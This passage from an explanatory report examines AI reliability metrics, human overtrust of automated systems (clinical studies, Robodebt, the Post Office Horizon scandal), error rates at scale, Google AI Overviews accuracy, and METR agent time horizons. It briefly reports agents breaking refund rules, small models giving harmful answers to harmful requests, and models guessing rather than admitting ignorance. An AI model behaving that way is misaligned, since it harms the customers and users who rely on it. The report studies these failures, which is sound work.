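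They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA, with 165 tasks, and τ-bench. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used the other 26. Where possible, they also turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output, which left only small sources of variation such as rounding and server load.

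Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. If *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds, then

outcome consistency = the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks

This score is based on the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly.

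Suppose two agents each attempt five refund requests five times, and both have an accuracy of 60%. The first agent always succeeds on three of the requests and always fails on the other two. Every request scores 1, so the agent's consistency is 1. The second agent succeeds in three runs out of five on every request. Each request scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04, so the agent's consistency is 0.04.

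The preprint's formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs didn't all agree, which made agents look less consistent than they were. Princeton corrected it after several readers noticed. The four most accurate agents now score between 0.81 and 0.87 for outcome consistency. An agent would score 0.85 if four of its five runs agreed on nearly a quarter of its tasks and all five agreed on the rest. That much variation is far from chaotic, but it is a lot for an agent that issues refunds without anyone checking.

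The researchers' main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

It is hard to judge what counts as a "small" difference on this scale, though. In the tracker, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.69, and one with 74.6% has 0.87. The gap looks narrow partly because even weak agents coped well with tool failures and format changes, which left little room to improve. But the more accurate agent's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is less than half the other's, at 0.13 compared with 0.31.

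The individual measures are more informative than the overall score. Newer models are generally better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, although most were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Newer models also break fewer rules, and their most common violation is charging or refunding the wrong amount. Serious violations are rare, but Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

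Other measures have hardly improved. On GAIA, newer models are no better at predicting which tasks they will fail, and some are worse. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Some models recover when a tool stops responding but still fail when a user rewords a request. Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways and don't always choose the same one.

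The study has clear limits, most of which its authors list. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. Each benchmark used only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might have changed the results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures is also partly a matter of taste. Consistency is good in an agent that handles refunds, but few people want a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time. Since some models work best with a little randomness, agents in everyday use may be less consistent than these results suggest.

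As long as agents are imperfect, reliability needs measuring separately, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. A more basic objection is that a capable enough model will also be reliable, since an agent that is always right is always consistent and can be fully confident every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

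Their own formula shows that the objection is partly right. An agent with accuracy *a* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy that minimum is 0.36, so the agent could be anywhere from erratic to perfectly consistent. At 99% it is 0.96, and measuring consistency adds little. Very high accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency, but it doesn't limit how severe the remaining errors can be, as with the payment screener's $100 million mistake.

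## When people and institutions trust a system more than its record warrants

A misleading test score does harm once people act on it. *Overtrust* is a person's confidence in a system minus the system's reliability. For a system that gives one answer at a time, researchers can measure overtrust by subtracting the share of answers that are right from the share the person expects to be right. If a doctor believes a diagnostic tool is right 95% of the time, but it is right 85% of the time in her clinic, her overtrust is 10 percentage points. If she believes a second tool is right 97% of the time, but it is right 99% of the time, she undertrusts it by 2 points, even if she follows its advice with nearly every patient.

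People can rely on a system often without overtrusting it. A bank clerk who accepts every decision of a 99.9% accurate payment screener, and expects one in a thousand to be wrong, has judged its accuracy correctly. He may still overtrust it by assuming that no mistake will cost more than $5.

### How much users think a language model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers, and the models' own confidence, with the share of answers that were right. People read a model's answer and explanation, then judged how likely the answer was to be right.

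Its measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Suppose people are 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 60% sure of 40 others, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the weighted average is 12 points.

The error was much larger for people than for the models, on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, most of it was overconfidence. People often gave high scores to answers that were much less likely to be right. The models had some information about their own uncertainty that was missing from their explanations. People may judge today's more accurate models better, if only because high confidence is now more often justified. Asking the model how sure it is solves only part of the problem,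 because Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are also overconfident on average.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In a 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey traced the problem to people having to divide their attention between the machine and their other work.

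Following wrong advice doesn't prove overtrust. A doctor who always follows a tool that is right 98% of the time will be wrong in the other 2% of cases, but she may still do better than she would alone. To demonstrate overtrust, an experiment has to show that people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right.

The most dramatic figures come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each one looked. With each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

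| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This comparison of right and wrong advice has no advice-free baseline, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping readers. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, which makes them a poor stand-in for a product that a hospital would keep. Other experiments include the missing baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the level people reached without any advice. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* reports that in a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' diagnostic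 accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw systematically biased AI predictions.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recorded experts' estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before they saw the AI's estimate. The important question was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments, the experts changed their answer to that question to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The sample had become too small for the planned statistical tests, so these are simple counts.

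The paper reports the 38 reversals as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But that rate is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have given in to wrong advice more than 7% of the times they received it.

That distinction matters when a developer reports a very low rate. In the trial behind *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read cases with and without their developers' AI system. Only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 0.2%, met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The system's prediction was wrong only 120 times, however. The rate of harm is a product:

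harm per use = share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice that replaces a right answer

In this trial, the AI was wrong in 2.3% of cases and misled the pathologists in 10% of those, so it made their readings worse in about 0.2% of all cases. If the AI had been wrong 30% of the time and the pathologists had been just as careful, that figure would have been 3%. The trial is still reassuring, because the pathologists improved with the AI more often than they got worse, and they resisted most of its mistakes.

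Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply copying the assessments. It is good evidence that the chatbot didn't change the notes much, but it can't show what doctors would do if the chatbot gave them a confident, wrong diagnosis.

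Experience seems to help, as it did with the mammograms. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a strong protective effect of further training among radiology residents, but it included only 20 of them. Explanations help less than one might expect. Doctors interviewed for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) were sceptical of language models largely because they couldn't see the evidence behind a conclusion. But *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that visual explanations didn't remove the harm from biased predictions in Jabbour's trial, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can even increase trust in wrong predictions. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, so a link to the decisive test result may be more useful than a fluent paragraph of reasoning.

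### When people distrust a good system

People also reject systems that would have helped them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people stake money on the forecasts of either a statistical model or a person. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and so seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

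The two results are compatible because people in the first set of experiments had just watched the algorithm fail, while those in the second were shown no record of its mistakes. Whether people trust a system therefore seems to depend on whether they have seen it err and whether they would have to give up their own judgment to follow it. Dratsch's radiologists fit this pattern, since they saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

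If so, people will tend to place too much trust in a system that rarely fails. A clerk who checks 200 decisions by the 99.9% accurate screener has an 82% chance of finding no mistakes. He learns almost nothing from those checks about the mistake that might empty a pension fund.

Medicine also has examples of apparent undertrust. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but a doctor and an AI working together were not clearly better than the AI alone. Some of these doctors made too little use of good advice. A general campaign to make people more suspicious of AI would make that problem worse.

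### Robodebt

An institution has no single level of confidence in a system, but its rules determine who has to prove what when the system and a person disagree. It can act as if the system were always right even when many of its staff know it isn't.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with their annual income in tax office data. It then relied on *income averaging*, which treats a year's earnings as if they had arrived in equal amounts every fortnight.

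Suppose a man earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses his job, and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so he appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight in which he reported nothing. The department then asks him to repay benefits he was entitled to. The arithmetic is consistent, but the result isn't a valid measure of what he earned while on benefits. An expert who reported to the later royal commission explained in The Conversation that the method suits people with stable earnings all year, but many benefit recipients, especially students, don't have stable earnings.

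At least three groups held evidence against the scheme:

- Recipients knew when they had worked. Many couldn't answer the department's letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes.
- Tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals, but the department went on using it.
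- Some officials had serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. The New Daily (2023) reports evidence to the commission that other bureaucrats ignored them.

The evidence didn't count because the department could lose an appeal over one person's debt without changing how it calculated everybody else's. The department also had a budget reason to continue. According to LSJ, a law journal, the government planned to apply the measure to more than 850,000 cases and collect more than A$1 billion. In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

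The Australian government took more than four years to correct Robodebt. The scheme began in July 2015 and was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful late that year, and the government settled a class action in 2020. By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and had collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them.

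Overtrust is too generous an explanation for some of this. Officials who ignored legal advice may have privately doubted the averages, or may never have asked whether they were right, but the effect on the man with the false debt was the same either way.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The Horizon affair in the United Kingdom affected far fewer people, but many of them went to prison or lost their property. Horizon was conventional accounting software that Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office used in its branches, and it wasn't AI either. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated this as theft or fraud by the subpostmaster, the person who ran the branch. Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon's figures.

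An earlier rule might have protected some of them. Under a 1984 statute, courts could admit computer evidence only if the prosecution met technical requirements meant to show that the computer was working properly. In 1995, according to Computer Weekly, the Post Office wrote to the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, to support changing the rule. The commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the rule ended in 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

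The subpostmasters knew they hadn't stolen anything, but they couldn't show why the figures were wrong. The Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the system containing the technical evidence that might have explained the errors. A subpostmaster who said she had no idea why money was missing sounded much like a thief. Each court saw only one branch and one defendant, but the Post Office could see that hundreds of previously trusted people had apparently started stealing.

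The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, disputes how much the presumption explains. Admitting a computer record as evidence doesn't prove that the record is accurate, and prosecutors still had to make their case. The magazine asks why defence lawyers didn't challenge evidence they could have challenged. The question is fair, and the presumption probably doesn't explain every conviction. But a lawyer needs some sign of a fault to challenge the software effectively, and the presumption removed the prosecution's duty to look for one.

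The subpostmasters won in the High Court in December 2019, twenty years after the first prosecutions, when the judge found that computer errors had caused shortfalls that the Post Office had blamed on them. The first convictions went to the Court of Appeal in June 2020, and the government later decided to overturn hundreds more. In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish, a longtime campaigner on the affair, says the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on "the indefensible".

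The correction is still incomplete. Before Horizon, some branches used a system called Capture, which according to Beamish also had a faulty program. Fewer than 30 people are seeking to clear their names over Capture. The first case is going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office is opposing it. The convicted woman has since died. Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that the Capture convictions are unsafe.

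### Whether English courts still presume that computers work

In January 2025 the UK government called for evidence on the legal presumption that computers work correctly (*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025), and it closed the consultation that April. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. It would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to address the problem through court rules and prosecution guidance. Lord Arbuthnot, a campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that this approach leaves the presumption in place.

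The official argument for keeping it, which Baroness Kidron quoted in Parallel Parliament's record of the bill, is that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. Trials would become extremely slow if prosecutors had to prove that every phone, camera and till was working. Chakrabarti's amendment largely addresses this, because it would require proof only where there is a reasonable challenge. Arbuthnot also cited a letter in which the minister said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He pointed out that criminal courts in both countries still function.

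The rule changes so far are narrow. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), the committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case, then approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The amendments deal with hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer and, according to the committee's agenda, are meant to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions. The next amending rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October 2026 and do not change the part on hearsay.

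### Who has a reason to look for mistakes

Sellers, buyers and the people harmed all face incentives that help overtrust persist. A seller usually quotes an average, as Epic did for its sepsis model. The average may be correct and helps sell the product, but a careful study of the worst failures costs money and gives competitors something to quote.

Buyers could measure outcomes themselves, but often don't. Baroness Hamwee sat on a House of Lords committee that investigated new technology in the justice system in 2022. She told the Lords that the committee had found plenty of enthusiasm for the technology but no matching commitment to evaluate it thoroughly, according to Parallel Parliament. A buyer may also have already announced the savings or dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

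An organisation that counts only successful complaints will underestimate its errors. Robodebt raised debts of A$1.73 billion against a little more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. Few people on benefits could hire a lawyer to dispute that amount, and someone who gave up and paid would look the same in the accounts as someone who owed the money. Similarly, each conviction of a subpostmaster could look like further evidence that Horizon worked.

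The people harmed have the strongest reason to find the fault but the least access to the system. Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the UK consultation, argues for moving the burden of proof to prosecutors and software developers. They hold the records, so they can usually investigate a suspected fault more cheaply than a defendant can. Moving the burden would also give them a reason to investigate before a case reaches court.

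The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent Australian research group, has warned that Robodebt could happen again, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. One of the group's examples is a tool that decides how much home care an older person receives. The tool often underestimates people's needs, and assessment staff may not correct its results. A bill that the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced in September 2026 would require Australian agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them, explain the reasons, and guarantee a right to review.

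## How small error rates become many errors

Someone who knows a system's exact error rate can still misjudge its consequences when millions of people use the system. The argument's second premise is that error rates stay above zero while the number of uses is very large. If so, one can ask how many failures to expect or how likely at least one failure is. These are different quantities, and even specialists sometimes confuse them.

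### The expected number and the chance of any

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails on a single use, so the chance that it works is 1 − *p*. If the uses are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another, the chance that *n* uses in a row all work is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Subtracting that from 1 gives the same formula as the earlier one for large mistakes:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

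The expected number of failures is simpler. Each use adds *p* on average, so *n* uses add *np*.

Suppose *p* is one in a million and people use the system a million times a day. The expected number of failures is one a day, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day is only about 63%. There are no failures on 37% of days, exactly one on another 37%, and two or more on the remaining 26%, which bring the average up to one.

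Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) conflate the two quantities in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Using these same numbers, they write that a language model would on average produce at least one harmful output each day, and they treat the probability of at least one such output, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as roughly equal to the expected number, *np*. This approximation is accurate only when *np* is well below 1.

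| Expected failures (*np*) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The slip doesn't weaken their argument, because people send language models billions of queries a day, and at that volume a one-in-a-million failure is practically certain. But it could mislead a hospital whose software fails once a year on average. The hospital has a 37% chance of a year with no failures, and its managers might take such a year as proof that someone had fixed the fault.

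### When the failure rate varies

The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that the uses are independent and that *p* is the same for each. The expected number of failures doesn't require independence, because averages add up whether or not the uses affect one another.

For language models, *p* varies widely. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email to trick people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it instead chose words at random in proportion to their likelihood, and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. The researchers also found that rewording a request,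 with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

This kind of variation makes less difference than one might expect if the uses are independent. Suppose that 990,000 of the day's million queries never fail and that each of the other 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance of failing. The expected number of failures is still one, and the chance of at least one failure is still 63%. For the same average rate, uneven rates can only raise that chance. In the extreme case, one query is certain to fail and the rest never do, so there is exactly one failure every day.

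The result is very different if the rate rises and falls for everyone at once. Suppose nothing can fail on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth day the rate is ten in a million. The average is still one failure a day, but a random day has only a 10% chance of any failure, and each bad day has about ten. A shared fault can produce this pattern, and neither *np* nor the formula for independent uses would show it.

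### Google's AI Overviews

In 2024 Google began to put AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model, at the top of its search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure their accuracy. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated copy of the Times article, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test language models. Oumi found that 85% of the answers were correct in October and 91% the following February, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The article adds that, because Google processes more than five trillion searches a year, it gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

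Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. In *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, Sims gives more than 57 million, which matches an error rate of 10%. Both figures are *np*, where *n* counts every Google search and *p* is the SimpleQA error rate.

But many searches don't show an overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026, and 13.7% of them showed an overview. At that rate, Google would show about 78 million overviews an hour, and 7 million of them would be wrong if the error rate were 9%. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of all searches show an overview, which gives about 26 million wrong answers an hour.

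The share of Google searches that return an overview depends on what people search for. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found a similar pattern in searches from March 2025. Just over half of the trending searches were about sport, so the share for all Google searches may differ noticeably from 13.7%.

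The error rate is at least as doubtful. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that SimpleQA included only questions that had a single indisputable answer and had caused GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to make something up. Everyday searches, such as those for the weather or a shop's opening hours, are rarely like this. Google's spokesperson made this objection, and added that the benchmark contains wrong answers and that Oumi had used one AI to grade another. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the complaint about unrepresentative questions was "somewhat valid", but that outside evaluations are crucial because companies have a conflict of interest.

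Google could settle the matter by publishing error rates for a random sample of real searches. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google has published no comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures. Google has published a test in which Gemini 3 alone was wrong 28% of the time, but it says overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results.

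Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, defends Oumi against some of the criticism. GPT-5 compared each overview with the benchmark's answer, and people checked small samples of the AI judges' decisions. Webb also notes that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 3 points is a third of the 9% error rate.

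Webb's account also shows that the 91% comes from 1,609 overviews, not 4,326. Of these, 1,472 were correct, so the claim about tens of millions of errors an hour rests on 137 wrong answers. Random error in a sample that size is only about 1.4 percentage points. But Oumi kept only overviews whose citations led to a passage it could find, and the ones it excluded may be wrong more or less often. As with the vaccine surveys, a larger sample wouldn't remove this possible bias. The improvement since October is also less certain than it appears from the headline figures. On the 158 questions Oumi could assess both times, the share of wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, a difference of about eight questions.

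Oumi's method can also understate the problem, because it marked an overview correct if it answered the question, even if it got some other fact wrong. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims, about 13 per overview, and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, conflicted with one another on 1.4%, and didn't mention 7.0%. If contradicted claims occur independently, the chance that an overview of 13 claims contains at least one is 1 − 0.973¹³, or about 30%. If they cluster in a few overviews, the share is lower. A contradicted claim may also be true, because the cited page may be wrong.

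The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that nobody tested whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results. This is the biggest gap in the study. If people who read the links themselves would be wrong 12% of the time, an overview that is wrong 9% of the time prevents three errors in every hundred searches, but if they would be wrong 5% of the time, it adds four.

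The examples in the Times article could support either case. An overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. The Wikipedia page it cited gave both years, so a careful reader might have made the same mistake. But a Toronto man who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died got an overview saying there were no credible reports of the death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. He noticed the contradiction, but many people probably wouldn't, since users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with an overview and 15% of those without, according to Pew Research Center figures that Chandler cites.

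"Tens of millions an hour" is therefore a weak estimate, and probably too high, because it applies an error rate from a small set of unusually hard questions to every search in the world. "Millions an hour" is easier to defend. Even if overviews appear on only 13.7% of searches and only 2% of them are wrong, there would be about 1.6 million errors an hour.

### Errors that build up within a task

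Unlike a search that returns one answer, an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and a single bad step can ruin it. Even a single use of the agent can therefore involve many chances to fail.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures them by the length of task they can complete. It times human experts on each task, then has agents attempt it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which it should succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR then fits a curve of success against task length. METR uses the same kind of curve to find the 80% horizon.

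Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for the shape of these curves. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, which statisticians call a *constant hazard*. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope. If *T* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task, then

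chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The horizon for a success rate *r* is *T* × ln *r* / ln 0.5, where *T* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent that can do one-hour tasks half the time could do 52-second tasks with 99% reliability. Each additional nine of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

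METR's early figures were close to this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes.

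Ord has since changed his mind about the constant hazard. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall. The curve's shape parameter, *k*, is 1 when the hazard is constant and lower when it falls. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

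The choice of curve makes a modest difference at 80% and a huge one at 99%. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the curves give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| METR's type of curve (log-logistic), with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of about 0.25 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Weibull with *k* = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |

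In Hamilton's own fits the gap was wider, with the Weibull curve giving a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve did. The log-logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord still leans towards the Weibull as more plausible before seeing the data. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", although a company needs them to know which jobs an agent can do without supervision.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's can't show whether the hazard falls as an agent works or whether some tasks are easier than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half. At 40 minutes, its overall success rate is 52%. If every task had the same constant hazard, that rate would drop to 27% at 80 minutes. The actual figure is 47%, so the hazard appears to fall even though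 it is constant within each task. This happens because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks by 40 minutes and still passes nearly all the easy ones at 80.

Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two explanations. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of runs, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. So in many cases the agent either can do a task or can't, and trying again won't help much. Zhao's own estimates for five leading models in METR's older data point to a hazard that rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's new view. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. His method also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, so it remains unclear how the hazard changes during a task.

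Agents have improved a great deal since Ord's first paper. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, though a correction in March later lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. Ord remarks that Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was great but its result at the higher reliability level of 80% was only average, and says the difference puzzles him. By May, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

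METR's tasks also lack some of the difficulties of many real jobs. Ord lists three ways the original tasks differ from ordinary work, all of which METR acknowledged: software can score every task automatically, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, and limits on resources are loose. An agent's time horizon may be much shorter for running an office, where colleagues change their minds and nobody writes down what counts as success.

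### Whether the error rate can reach zero

If engineers could bring *p* to zero, it wouldn't matter how large *n* became. The best-known argument that they can't, at least for language models, is *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli. *Hallucination* usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact, but the paper defines it more broadly, as any output that differs from the correct one.

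The proof uses diagonalisation. It lists all possible models of some kind and all possible questions, then constructs a world in which the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the second model's answer, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong infinitely often.

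The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on how often a particular product fails. The "correct" answers come from a function constructed so that the models get it wrong, and nobody has shown that the answers to questions about museums or card payments follow such a function. Infinitely many mistakes can also be a negligible share of infinitely many questions, so a model could satisfy the theorem and never make a mistake that anyone sees. The inevitability argument depends on an error rate above zero on the questions people actually ask, which the theorem doesn't establish.

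*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on text alone will leave a model with errors, particularly about arbitrary facts such as birthdays that appear only once in the training data and follow no pattern. But a model can say it doesn't know instead of giving a false answer. A program that answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent anything.

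They blame much of the guessing on how people score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that guesses can gain and never lose. Their remedy is to set a confidence threshold *c* and deduct *c*/(1 − *c*) points for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is *r* can then expect

*r* − (1 − *r*) × *c*/(1 − *c*)

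points from answering, which is above zero only if *r* is greater than *c*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure does better to say that it doesn't know.

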